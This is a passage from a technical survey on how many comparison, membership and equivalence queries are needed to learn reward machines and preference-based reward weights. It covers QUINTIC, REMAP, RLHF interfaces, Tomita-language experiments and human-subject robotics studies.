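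Some machines have no useful references. Suppose an agent makes eight moves, each left or right, and then delivers. A right turn gives a reward of 4 on the first move, and this reward doubles with each move, up to 512 on the eighth. A left turn gives 0. Delivering after exactly eight moves gives 1 or 2, depending on the route, and delivering earlier gives 0. After any delivery or a ninth move, the machine gives no more reward.

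Before delivery, every total is a multiple of 4, and two different eight-move routes have totals at least 4 apart. A bonus of 1 or 2 therefore never changes which of two sequences is better, and never creates or breaks a tie. The 256 routes allow 2²⁵⁶ possible rules for the bonus, and the teacher's order is the same under all of them. One rule gives a bonus of 2 when the first and last moves are the same. A reward machine with 18 states can represent this rule, and L# could learn it from value queries, but comparisons give no information about it.

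### QUINTIC searches for what the order leaves open

Hsiung and colleagues wrote QUINTIC for this problem. It learns quantitative automata, which produce an output at every step and combine the outputs by a fixed rule, such as a sum, a discounted sum or a product. The learner knows the rule and the finite list of outputs, and the teacher compares the combined values without error.

As in REMAP, the table contains variables, but each variable now represents the reward of a sequence's last step, and each comparison becomes an inequality between sums of variables. To decide whether two last steps earned the same, QUINTIC has two rules for undiscounted sums:

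- It compares the two sequences before and after the last step. If one was behind before and is level or ahead afterwards, it earned more in that step. If the two were level both times, they earned the same. If one was ahead both times, the rule gives no answer.
- It compares each sequence with its own prefix, which gives the sign of each reward. If the signs differ, so do the rewards, and if both are 0 they are equal. If both are positive or both negative, the rule gives no answer.

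When neither rule gives an answer, the learner has to guess. For the courier this happens with every pair of parcels. Discounting makes guessing more common, because the first rule then works only for sequences of equal length.

A constraint solver makes the guesses. It looks for an assignment that satisfies all the inequalities and sets as many undecided pairs equal as possible, since more equalities usually mean fewer states. If the resulting table isn't closed and consistent, QUINTIC expands it, makes more comparison queries and guesses again. Once it has a machine, it tests each choice of numbers that fits with an equivalence query. If all of them fail, it goes back and changes an earlier guess. QUINTIC limits how many rounds of guessing it may chain together and raises the limit by one whenever all chains of that length have failed. This iterative deepening prevents the search from following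 one wrong guess forever.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that the search covers all automata, that it ends, and that it returns an automaton with the fewest possible states. They give no bound on the number of queries. As far as their proof shows, the learner might try every chain of guesses up to the necessary length. With 20 undecided variables and three possible rewards, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, assignments to guess from before the inequalities exclude any.

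Counterexamples are also less informative than in REMAP, where each one gives the number for a whole class of sequences. If the learner proposes that the second employer always pays 1, the teacher may return xx with a total of 3. The learner then knows that one parcel paid 1 and the other 2, but not which paid which. This may be why, in the experiments, telling the learner the correct total instead of only rejecting the proposed one didn't reliably reduce the number of guesses, though it did tend to shorten the solver's running time.

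The experiments tested QUINTIC on 25 target automata with simulated teachers, running each variant 100 times on each target. QUINTIC learned all 25. On average it asked at least as many comparisons as REMAP, which learned the same automata from final outputs. QUINTIC needs larger tables because it can write a total as a sum only if the table also contains the intermediate sequences, and wrong guesses expand the table further. Under discounted sums, some targets produced more than 1,000 undecided pairs, although QUINTIC typically resolved them with no more than 50 guesses. Solver time was often a bigger problem than the number of guesses. These results show that the search is practical for small machines, but not how the number of comparisons grows with n.

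### Noisy answers can reveal distances

A teacher who sometimes errs can give more information than one who never does. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an agent learns from people's judgements instead of a programmed reward. It assumes that a person prefers one trajectory to another with probability σ(d), where d is the first trajectory's return minus the second's and σ is a known, increasing function. In the common Bradley–Terry model, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a trajectory whose return is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose return is higher by 2 is preferred 88% of the time. The learner can therefore estimate d by repeating the same comparison and recording how often each trajectory is preferred.

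Their method, the preference-to-reward interface, sits between the teacher and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that expects numerical rewards:

- It runs a random policy once to get a fixed reference trajectory, τ₀.
- It keeps a set of all reward functions that fit the answers so far.
- When the algorithm wants the reward of a trajectory τ, and all functions in the set nearly agree on the difference between τ and τ₀, the interface returns that difference without asking anyone.
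- Otherwise it asks the teacher to compare τ with τ₀ many times, converts the share of wins into a difference, and removes the functions that no longer fit.

One reference is enough here, whereas exact answers needed 401. Every reward still contains an unknown constant because the return of τ₀ is never learned. This constant doesn't affect which policy is best when it is the same for every trajectory.

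The number of queries grows as d_R²/(α²g²), up to logarithmic factors, where g is the reward error the algorithm tolerates and α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible differences in return. The eluder dimension, d_R, measures how many trajectories in a row can have rewards that are not predictable from the rewards of the earlier ones. The algorithm needs no more interaction with the environment than it would if it observed rewards directly.

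With the slope α, a large offset is a problem again because measuring it takes many comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, a trajectory that is better by 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one that is better by 11 about once in 60,000. Telling these apart takes hundreds of thousands of answers, while differences near zero take only dozens. The method also depends on independent answers to the same question. When Wang and colleagues extend it to rankings of several trajectories, they find it improbable that one evaluator would independently rank several copies of the same pair. The same doubt applies to asking one person about one pair a thousand times.

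If σ jumps straight from 0 to 1, so that the trajectory with the higher return always wins, the best policy can be impossible to identify. Suppose one action always returns 1 and another returns 0 or z with equal probability, where z is greater than 1. The learner only sees the order 0, 1, z, which is the same for z = 1.5 and z = 10, but the second action is worse on average in the first case and better in the second. The best policy can also be impossible to identify if the learner doesn't know σ.

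These results don't require the reward to be Markov (dependent only on the current step). The teacher may judge whole trajectories, as long as the true reward belongs to a class that the learner knows. But the bound is only useful if d_R is small, and for reward machines it can be exponential in n. For the combination lock with 65,536 codes, knowing that the first 60,000 codes give no reward doesn't tell the learner whether the next one does. So d_R is at least 65,535 for a class that includes every such lock, although each lock needs only ten states.

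### The minimum number of comparisons for Markov rewards

Drago and colleagues assume a Markov reward and ask how many comparisons are needed to learn it. Their environment has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and the reward for a state-action pair may differ from step to step. Many reward functions produce the same answers (adding a constant to every reward changes no answer, for example), so the goal is to find the set of compatible rewards, those that reproduce the teacher's answers on every pair of trajectories.

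If two trajectories differ in a single step, comparing their total returns tells the learner which reward at that step is larger, since the rewards at all other steps cancel. The learner must at least sort the SA state-action pairs by reward at each of the H steps. The table shows what this means for a grid of 25 cells with four actions and 20 steps, so SA = 100.

| Teacher and learner | Comparisons needed | In the example |
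|---|---|---|
| exact order, learner fixes all questions in advance | at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 | 99,000 |
| exact order, learner adapts to the answers | at least of order HSA log₂(SA) | about 10,500 |
| teacher states the exact probability of each preference | H(SA − 1) | 1,980 |

The total of 10,500 is 20 times the 525 comparisons needed to sort 100 items. This is only a lower bound, because sorting within each step doesn't determine how rewards compare between steps. If a good choice gives a reward of 1 at the first step and z at the second, the learner also has to know whether z is greater than 1 to rank the two good choices.

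The third row assumes the Bradley–Terry model and is unrealistic, as the three researchers say, because people don't state probabilities. It shows again that probabilities reveal how far apart two returns are. A learner who sees only individual noisy answers can estimate these probabilities. Drago and colleagues give a method that does this with a polynomial number of queries, of order (SA)⁴H/(ε²v²) when rewards aren't too large. Here ε is the permitted error, and v is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the questions, where p is the probability of preferring the first trajectory. For the grid, (SA)⁴H alone is two billion. The method needs the fewest queries when v is close to its maximum of 1/4, so the learner does best to compare trajectories that are nearly equally good. They regard this as a possible limitation of the Bradley–Terry model, since one would expect a clear preference to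 be more informative than a near tie.

They also prove that when answers are exact, leaving out a single necessary question can, in the worst case, produce the largest possible error in the reward, because the missing answer may decide which of two trajectories receives almost all of the reward.

The reward is assumed to be Markov because learning an arbitrary reward on whole trajectories would require asking about every trajectory at least once. There are (SA)^H trajectories, which is 10⁴⁰ for the grid. A reward machine lies between Markov and arbitrary rewards, since its reward depends on the past only through which of n states the machine is in. If the learner already knew the machine's states and transitions, it could treat each combination of grid state and machine state as one state. The reward would then be Markov, with nSA state-action pairs at each step instead of SA.

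Their lower bounds still wouldn't carry over directly, because they depend on the learner being able to build any trajectory, and in particular to change one step and leave the others alone. With a reward machine, changing one step can change the machine's state at every later step, so the rest of the return no longer cancels. For example, skipping the coffee changes the reward for reaching the office. Wang and colleagues don't permit artificial trajectories, because people may find it hard to judge something that no agent would produce.

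### Is a polynomial bound known?

No published result seems to give a polynomial bound on the number of return comparisons needed to learn an arbitrary n-state reward machine. Several recent papers study closely related problems. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) models rewards that depend on a person's changing internal state, with either numerical or comparison feedback, but it studies how an agent should learn to act, not how to recover an automaton. Shehab and colleagues recover reward machines from trajectories and the agent's policy, without comparing returns. Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, in *PALS* (2026), extend L* with a teacher who states preferences, but the automaton they learn is a policy for playing a game.

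If the learner may propose any hypothesis, polynomially many equivalence queries are enough without any comparisons, because Angluin's majority-vote strategy also works for returns. For six states, four letters and three rewards there are at most 18²⁴ machines, so about 100 counterexamples suffice. But the strategy is still impractical, because the learner would have to keep track of about 10³⁰ machines and the teacher would have to check a hypothesis that combines all of them.

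There is reason to doubt that a general polynomial bound exists for practical learners, which propose machines of moderate size. Angluin proved in 1990 that a learner cannot learn all automata with polynomially many queries if it can make only equivalence queries and propose only automata of polynomial size. In the eight-move example, comparisons give no information about the bonus rule, so the learner can find it only through equivalence queries. The same construction works for any number of moves, and the number of states stays polynomial as long as the bonus rule is simple. Together, Angluin's result and this construction suggest that return comparisons cannot replace value queries in general, although the combined argument appears to be unpublished.

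The construction needs rewards that double with every move, up to 512 for eight moves and over two million for twenty. With small whole-number rewards, different routes soon have equal totals, and a tie between two routes can reveal a difference in their bonuses. It seems to be an open question whether an n-state machine with rewards of, say, 0, 1 and 2 always has a polynomial learner when no references are available.

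## Query counts in gridworld experiments

The bounds so far describe the hardest machine of a given size and the least helpful teacher. The experiments in this section use small benchmark tasks, and a program that already knows the right machine, rather than a person, answers every question.

### REMAP on 14 tasks

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on four tasks in OfficeWorld, the office grid from the first section, and ten in CraftWorld, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft. The office tasks include delivering coffee and mail to a room and patrolling between rooms. In CraftWorld the agent collects materials and makes tools in a fixed order while avoiding hazards. They ran the learner 100 times on each task because the number of comparisons varies with quicksort's random choice of pivots.

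They then plotted the number of comparisons, C, against N, the number of distinct sequences in the final table, and fitted the curve C = 0.2114 N ln N, which accounts for 99.3% of the variation in C (R² = 0.993). Another version of the paper gives the coefficient as 0.2121. L* would fill the same table with N membership queries, so by this fit about 0.21 ln N comparisons replace one membership query on average.

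| Sequences in the table, N | Membership queries (L*) | Comparisons (fitted curve) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,460 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 19,471 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 243,383 | 2.4 |

The curve is too low for small tables. REMAP puts all its sequences into a single order, so a chain of comparisons must connect any two of them, and connecting N sequences takes at least N − 1 comparisons. For 50 sequences, that is at least 49 comparisons, but the curve gives 41. The curve stays below N − 1 until about 110 sequences.

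For larger tables, REMAP makes surprisingly few comparisons. Quicksort needs about 2N ln N comparisons on average to sort N different items, more than nine times as many as REMAP makes. REMAP needs fewer because reward machines have few outputs, so many sequences tie, and a sequence that ties with the pivot needs no further comparisons. If 85% of the sequences have output 0 and the rest have output 1, sorting them in one batch takes about 1.26 comparisons per sequence, however many there are.

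The number of comparisons per sequence therefore need not grow with ln N. It probably grew in these experiments because REMAP merges each new batch step by step into the old list, and larger tables tend to need more batches. A high R² doesn't establish logarithmic growth, since the largest tables dominate the fit. A learner that keeps one representative for each output would avoid the growth, and with two known outputs it would stay at one comparison per sequence.

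C leaves out the teacher's work on equivalence queries. In the exact version of the experiment, the teacher runs the hypothesis and the true machine side by side until their outputs differ, which only a program holding the true machine can do. In the sampling version, the teacher tests a fixed number of random sequences. As this number rose, the learned machine was more often exactly right, and the reward lost by an agent trained on it fell to zero on all 14 tasks. But with 500 tests per query and up to eight queries, the teacher may have to check 4,000 outputs that C leaves out.

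The queries are about sequences of letters, each standing for an event, and the teacher answers them even when no agent could produce those events in that order. Hsiung and colleagues used the grids only after the queries were finished, to train agents on the learned machines for 200,000 steps in OfficeWorld and two million in CraftWorld.

### Choosing between two kinds of question

The learner of Shah and colleagues, which mixes membership queries with comparisons, has no table. A SAT solver, which is a constraint solver for true-or-false variables, finds small automata that fit all the answers so far. The learner then chooses a question as follows:

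- It takes two automata that still fit, and up to four sequences, including at least one that only one of the automata accepts.
- From these sequences it picks the membership query and the comparison that would leave the fewest candidates in the worst case.
- It gives each of the two questions a loss, and picks one at random with odds that favour the lower loss.

The loss is the cost of the question, divided by the cost of the more expensive kind of question, times the share of candidates that remain after the answer. One rule estimates the loss by assuming the answer that leaves the most candidates, excluding "incomparable", which never rules any out. The other averages the losses of past questions of the same kind. Exp4, a standard algorithm for repeated choices, gradually gives more weight to whichever rule has done better.

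Suppose a membership query costs 8 and a comparison costs 1. A membership query that eliminates half the candidates has a loss of 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. A comparison that eliminates none has a loss of 1/8 × 1 = 0.125, so the learner favours the useless comparison. This happens whenever a membership query costs more than twice as much as a comparison. Shah and colleagues expect the averaging rule to return the learner to membership queries when comparisons stop helping, but by this formula it won't at high costs.

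### Comparisons per membership query avoided

The main example is a robot that moves over coloured tiles. The robot is given in advance the requirement to reach a yellow recharging tile and avoid red lava. It has to learn that after stepping on a blue water tile, it must visit a brown drying tile before a yellow one. The simulated teacher uses a randomly generated order that respects membership, and about a tenth of the pairs are incomparable.

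A version of L* needed 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries on this task, not counting questions that the robot's prior knowledge already answered. Shah and colleagues' learner asked more questions overall, but fewer than 11 membership queries once they penalized each one four times as heavily as a comparison. Each time they doubled this penalty, the learner asked on average 2.03 more comparisons for every membership query it dropped.

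This is close to the earlier calculation, in which a forced choice gave half a bit and a membership query gave one. The agreement may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes evenly mixed outputs. The figure was 2.4 in another experiment, where the learner had to find out how long a passenger would wait and how close to other cars they would drive. However, that teacher often answered "equal", which gives more information than a strict answer.

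On other tasks, it takes many more comparisons to replace one membership query. Shah and colleagues also used the Tomita languages, seven sets of sequences of 0s and 1s that are a common benchmark for automaton learning, and averaged 20 runs on each. The table compares a learner that asks only membership queries with one that treats a membership query as equivalent to 8 comparisons. The last two columns give the weighted totals, with each membership query counted as 8 and each comparison as 1.

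| Language | Membership queries, no comparisons | Membership queries, cost 8 | Comparisons, cost 8 | Comparisons per membership query avoided | Total cost, no comparisons | Total cost, with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 3.5 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 8.6 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
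| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 12.1 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

Comparisons more than halved the cost for language 5, but for languages 4 and 7 the learner would have done better without them.

The difference probably comes from the candidates the learner has to tell apart. Language 4 contains every sequence without three 0s in a row, and language 7 every sequence of the form 0…01…10…01…1, where any of the four blocks may be empty. The natural simpler guesses for these languages are nested. For example, every sequence without two 0s in a row is also in language 4. As noted earlier, comparisons can fail to separate such candidates.

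Language 5 requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Two natural guesses are "an even number of 0s" and "an even number of 1s". Each accepts sequences that the other rejects, so a single strict answer is enough to rule out one of them.

Shah and colleagues designed the teacher's order for the Tomita languages by hand, and it also contained information that the learner did not use. For instance, of two rejected sequences, the teacher prefers the one that took longer to reach a state from which acceptance is impossible. As with the combination lock earlier, a learner designed to use this rule could have learned much more from each answer.

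Two scaling experiments, with ten runs for each setting, show the same contrast. One uses languages that generalise language 4 by allowing at most one, two, three or four 0s in a row, which takes three to six states. The other uses languages over a single letter that accept a sequence if its length is a multiple of n, so the machine is a ring of n states.

| Machine | States | Membership queries, cost 1 | Comparisons, cost 1 | Membership queries, cost 8 | Comparisons, cost 8 | Extra comparisons per membership query avoided |
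|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| limited runs of 0s | 3 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 34.1 | 14.1 |
| limited runs of 0s | 4 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 12.9 |
| limited runs of 0s | 5 | 23.3 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 147.2 | 24.6 |
| limited runs of 0s | 6 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 23.6 | 218.6 | 20.9 |
| ring | 5 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| ring | 10 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| ring | 20 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 17.8 | 1.8 |
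| ring | 40 | 18.7 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 31.4 | 3.2 |

The rates in the last column compare cost 8 with cost 1, so they leave out the membership queries the learner already saves at cost 1. This is why the four-state machine, Tomita language 4, has a rate of 12.9 here and 8.6 above. On this machine, the learner saves 4.1 membership queries at cost 1 using only 2.6 comparisons for each, and further savings take more comparisons per query.

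The loss formula appears to cause much of the waste. With six states, the learner tuned to count each membership query as 8 comparisons has a total of 8 × 23.6 + 218.6 = 407. The learner tuned to count each one as 1 comparison asks more membership queries, but its total is only 294 even when each is counted as 8. It has the lower total on all four machines in this family. A learner could avoid most of this waste by checking how many candidates each answer eliminates and stopping its comparisons when the answers no longer rule any out.

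For language 6, Shah and colleagues also had the teacher answer some questions wrongly, and the learner needed more questions as the error rate rose.

### Learners that watch rewards or behaviour

Other learners get their answers from the environment, so a single query can take several attempts. Rens and colleagues' agent, described in the first section, has to make a sequence happen before it can see the rewards. If each intended event occurs with probability 0.9, a five-event sequence takes about 1.7 attempts on average. With probability 0.5, it takes 32. A count of table entries does not include these repeated attempts.

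Hsiung and colleagues describe several learners of this type that adapt L*. Gaon and Brafman (2020) and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021) use tables whose entries can take only two values, as in Angluin's original L*. A task with several rewards therefore needs more tables or more entries per sequence. Tappler and colleagues (2019) and Dohmen and colleagues (2022) record how often each reward occurred, because in their settings the same sequence can produce different rewards. Filling one entry then means repeating the sequence, and estimating a probability of about one half with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 repetitions.

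Shehab and colleagues study a learner that sees how an expert behaves but never observes rewards. Each query consists of two histories that end in the same grid cell. If the expert's action probabilities differ after the two histories, the reward machine must be in different states. If they are the same, the learner concludes nothing, because an expert may act alike in two different states. Each query requires exact probabilities, which in practice a learner would have to estimate from many recorded runs.

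The method was tested on a 4 × 4 grid, where the robot sometimes slipped into a neighbouring cell. In one task, the robot patrolled four areas in order. The learner started with all 6,895 histories of up to six steps, which left 1,152 machines that fit. It then lengthened the histories one step at a time and asked about at most 250 pairs at each length. By length 13, after at most 1,750 pairs beyond the starting data, it had found the right machine in 96.6% of 30 runs. When the learner chose pairs at random, an average of 378 machines still fit at length 13.

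The right machine appears 36 times among the solutions, under different names for its states and events. If the other machines are also repeated 36 times, the 1,152 solutions are 32 different machines, and five questions that each halved the candidates would have been enough. The learner chooses pairs that divide the candidates as evenly as possible. But a pair helps only if the expert's behaviour differs, and many of the 250 pairs in a batch may rule out the same machines.

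In the other task, the robot carries goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point around a danger zone. The learner began with histories of length three. More than 150,000 machines still fitted at that point, and the learner kept 10,000 of them. It found the right machine in all 15 runs by length 12, after at most 2,250 pairs. Random pairs hadn't narrowed down the candidates by length 20.

### Bounds beside measurements

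The table below compares these counts with the bounds. The lower bounds assume a learner without equivalence queries. For the machines with known sizes, except the ring, they come from the counting argument, which allows four possible answers per question for mixed questions. The ring's learner needs at least 20 questions because it must see a sequence ending in each of the 40 states to know that state's output, and one comparison covers two sequences.

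The upper bound for REMAP assumes binary search in a fully sorted list, and the one for the tile task is the L* formula. The learner of Shah and colleagues has no polynomial guarantee of its own, so the column gives the worst case for L# instead. The formulas assume counterexamples of at most eight letters, or 64 letters for the ring.

| Learner and task | States, letters | What is counted | Lower bound | Measured | Upper bound |
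|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMAP, fitted curve at N = 10,000 | varies | comparisons | 9,999 | 19,471 | 123,617 |
| L*, robot's tile rule | 3, 4 | membership queries | 15 | 11 | 285 |
| Shah and colleagues, Tomita 5 | 4, 2 | membership queries | 8 | 11.4 | 76 |
| Shah and colleagues, Tomita 4 | 4, 2 | membership queries | 8 | 16.6 | 76 |
| Shah and colleagues, Tomita 7 | 5, 2 | membership queries | 12 | 18.7 | 109 |
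| Shah and colleagues, runs of 0s, cost 1 | 6, 2 | both kinds | 8 | 67.0 | 148 |
| Shah and colleagues, runs of 0s, cost 8 | 6, 2 | both kinds | 8 | 242.2 | 148 |
| Shah and colleagues, ring, cost 1 | 40, 1 | both kinds | 20 | 26.5 | 3,527 |
| Shehab and colleagues, patrol | 4 states | length of histories | none | 13 | 256 |

We worked out the size of the tile machine ourselves. The water rule needs the states "dry", "wet" and "rule broken", and we assume that the four colours are the only letters. The measured count of 11 is below the lower bound of 15 because L* also had two equivalence queries and the robot's prior knowledge. In addition, the bound applies to the hardest machine of this size, and the tile rule is not the hardest. The 256 in the last row is a history length, and Shehab and colleagues prove that longer histories can't add anything. This length is the number of grid cells,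 16, times the square of the number of machine states.

Most of the measured counts are well below the upper bounds. A small task used by Hsiung and colleagues, in which the agent brings paper to a desk without running into an obstacle, illustrates why. If the reward comes once, on delivery, the Moore machine has four states: no paper, has paper, just delivered, and a dead state for everything after a delivery or a collision. There are three events, p for paper, d for desk and t for an obstacle, and their combinations give eight letters.

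REMAP begins by guessing that the output is always 0. If the teacher returns pd, the learner adds the column d and proposes a three-state machine that treats a collision as a fresh start. The teacher then returns tpd, and the learner adds the column pd and finds the fourth state. The final table contains 135 sequences, whereas the theorem allows up to 684. The theorem assumes five counterexamples instead of two, each adding three new prefixes.

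Even the table of 135 sequences is larger than necessary. The second counterexample adds the prefixes t, tp and tpd, which all lead to the dead state, so one of them would be enough. Without tp and tpd, the table would have 91 sequences. Counterexamples found by random sampling are often longer and add more of these redundant rows. A random five-letter sequence can add 40 rows of three cells each, while L# would need about three queries to process it. This is consistent with the experiments, in which REMAP used many more comparisons with a sampling teacher than with an exact one.

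The size of the alphabet affects the number of queries even more. Four of the eight letters contain t, and all four have the same effect, but the learner has to test each of them from every state. If only one event can happen at a time and the learner knows it, three letters are enough, and the table shrinks from 135 sequences to 45. In six of the CraftWorld tasks, the original reward machines didn't specify what happens when two events occur together. Hsiung and colleagues added a state to settle this, and each added state needs a transition for every letter. In an office with 256 possible letters, most of the queries would be about combinations that never occur.

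Sparse rewards reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank sequences, since most tie at 0, but they also make each answer less informative. Learning the Tomita languages from membership queries alone takes 1.4 to 2.1 times as many queries as the counting bound, partly because the learner can often predict the answer. For the combination lock, where almost every answer is 0, the same effect multiplies the count by thousands unless the teacher supplies the code.

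None of the 14 gridworld tasks requires a search like that, because the exact teacher finds a counterexample whenever one exists. The ring experiment shows how much this helps. On average, the learner identified a 40-state machine with 18.7 membership queries and 7.8 comparisons, but it also made 22.6 equivalence queries. A counterexample can reveal a length at which the machine accepts again, and the solver then looks for the smallest ring that fits, so the learner doesn't have to examine every state. Shah and colleagues call the equivalence queries highly informative and note that the other queries contributed less as a result.

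## Query counts in robotics studies

The teachers in the gridworld experiments were programs, which can answer thousands of questions without tiring. In the robotics studies below, people compared trajectories, and each participant answered between 6 and 30 questions per task. The reward they taught was simpler than an automaton, because it was a weighted sum of a few features that a designer had already chosen, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. The robot only had to learn the weights.

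### Why a few weights need few answers

Let Φ(A) be the vector of the d feature totals along trajectory A, and let w be the vector of their weights. The return of A is the weighted sum w · Φ(A). If a person prefers A to B, then w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) is positive, so the answer rules out every w on one side of a hyperplane. A well-chosen pair rules out about half of the weights that are still possible. The learner needs only the direction of w, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answer.

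With two features, the direction is an angle, and six perfect halvings narrow 360° down to 5.6°. More features mean more directions to tell apart. To guarantee coming within 10° of the right direction, a learner with forced-choice answers needs at least 8 of them for three features, 10 for four, 13 for five and 21 for eight. These figures come from dividing the surface of a sphere by the area within 10° of a point. Before rounding, each additional feature adds fewer than three answers.

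By the counting bound, a transition table with six states and four letters needs at least 47 yes-or-no answers. It needs more partly because an answer about where one letter leads from one state usually gives no information about the other transitions. One comparison, in contrast, restricts all d weights at once, and the weights determine the return of every trajectory, including those nobody has seen. A small error also matters less for weights. If w is off by 10°, the robot still ranks most trajectories correctly, whereas one wrong transition in the coffee reward machine may reward the agent for arriving without coffee.

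The saving depends on the designer supplying the right features. A feature can depend on the whole history. For example, a feature that equals 1 if the agent reached the office after getting coffee would let a linear learner represent the coffee errand with a single weight, but defining that feature amounts to writing the automaton by hand.

### Picking the next pair

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal, which means choosing the pair whose comparison should eliminate the most candidate weights. That year, Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on comparisons and picked pairs on which several networks disagreed. Much of the later work uses expected information gain instead.

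Volume removal is flawed because it favors queries whose answers the robot can't predict. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that it gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories. Nobody can predict which one a person will pick, but the choice reveals nothing about the reward.

Information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty:

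gain = H(answer, given the robot's belief) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

Here H is the entropy in bits. The first term is high if the robot doesn't know what the person will say, and the second is low if the person will find the question easy. Suppose a person cares only about speed or only about safety, and the robot thinks both are equally likely. The person answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, so a larger difference in return makes the answer more predictable.

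| Pair | Difference in return, if speed matters | Difference, if safety matters | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast and risky, slow and safe | +3 | −3 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| slightly faster, slightly safer | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| two identical trajectories | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Volume removal gives all three pairs the same score. Information gain picks the first.

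The learner draws a sample of weights from its current belief, estimates the gain of each candidate pair from the sample, and shows the person the best one. It then multiplies the probability of each w by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer. In several of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues searched 500,000 prepared pairs for every question. The method plans only one question ahead, and they note that it is not guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence. If each question has a cost, their stopping rule ends the process when no pair's gain exceeds its cost.

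### Three studies with human teachers

Bıyık and colleagues first asked 15 people to teach a robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle, a task with three features. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. They rated the robot better at the task when it had learned from the comparisons as well. These ratings are the only measure of accuracy, because nobody knows the participants' true reward weights.

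Participants did not find the comparisons easier to give than the demonstrations, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds while the computer generated each pair. Fifteen such waits take more than 11 minutes, not counting the time to watch the trajectories and answer.

In a second study, participants answered 30 forced-choice questions, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and throwing tasks with four features each, and 12 did so with the physical arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

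The learner in *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples several possible reward weights, computes the best trajectory for each, and compares these trajectories with one another. It also changes the environment it asks about, for example by moving objects around a table, to reveal differences that the original scene would hide. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) tested an earlier version, in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, on a grid with four types of terrain and on street maps. It converged to the true reward in fewer questions than previous methods.

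Twenty-five people took part in the 2026 study, answering six comparisons per task. The researchers told them what to prefer so they could measure accuracy against a known reward. The median correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.97 in a table task with four features and 0.78 in a navigation task with five. Two older ways of generating questions reached 0.75 and 0.51 on the table task, and 0.57 and 0.38 on navigation.

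The correlation of 0.97 is probably higher than six answers would give for an arbitrary preference. If all four features varied over the same range, that correlation would put the learned weights about 14° from the true ones. Six forced choices can produce only 64 different estimates, and 64 directions come within 14° of at most a fifth of all possible preferences. But every participant was expressing the same preference, and two of its four weights were close to zero. Tung and colleagues also simulated ten users with varied preferences, who needed about 10 answers to pass 0.95 in a table task. In navigation they needed around 16, and the final correlation was 0.906.

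In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start with a robot that people have already taught by demonstration and ask only about what the demonstrations left unclear. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer it carefully around a laptop but forget about its distance from people. The learner keeps its estimated weight for the laptop, discards the one for people, and assumes that distractors such as an apple have weights near zero. Most of the comparisons therefore go towards learning a single weight, although the reward has eight features.

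Twelve people each answered 80 comparisons, 10 for each of two tasks under four conditions. The robot performed better when it started from the corrected estimate and when it told people which feature to pay attention to, and each change helped more when combined with the other. The robot received the correct diagnosis of what was unclear, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the diagnosis is wrong.

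Directing people's attention may have a drawback when they answer more questions. In the simulations, its benefit peaked after a few answers and then shrank if only one feature was unclear, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant also said they liked doing the balancing themselves.

### Simulated answers in larger problems

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) combines comparisons with language. A simulated user describes the preference in a sentence, and a language model turns the sentence into a first guess at the weights. In a route-planning task with ten features, the learner predicted 85% to 88% of preferences correctly after five comparisons, depending on the language model, compared with 79% without language. The gap narrowed with more comparisons. In a household task with five features, the learner predicted 83% to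 92% correctly after five comparisons with language and 82% without.

They also let the user decline a question when the two routes were too similar in what mattered most. In the routing task, the user could answer about 64% of all pairs, but only 43% of those the learner picked for being hard to predict. At that rate, 30 questions produce about 13 answers. This tendency to pick questions the user can't answer is the weakness that Bıyık and colleagues found in volume removal. When a language model screened out difficult questions, the share the user could answer rose to 58%.

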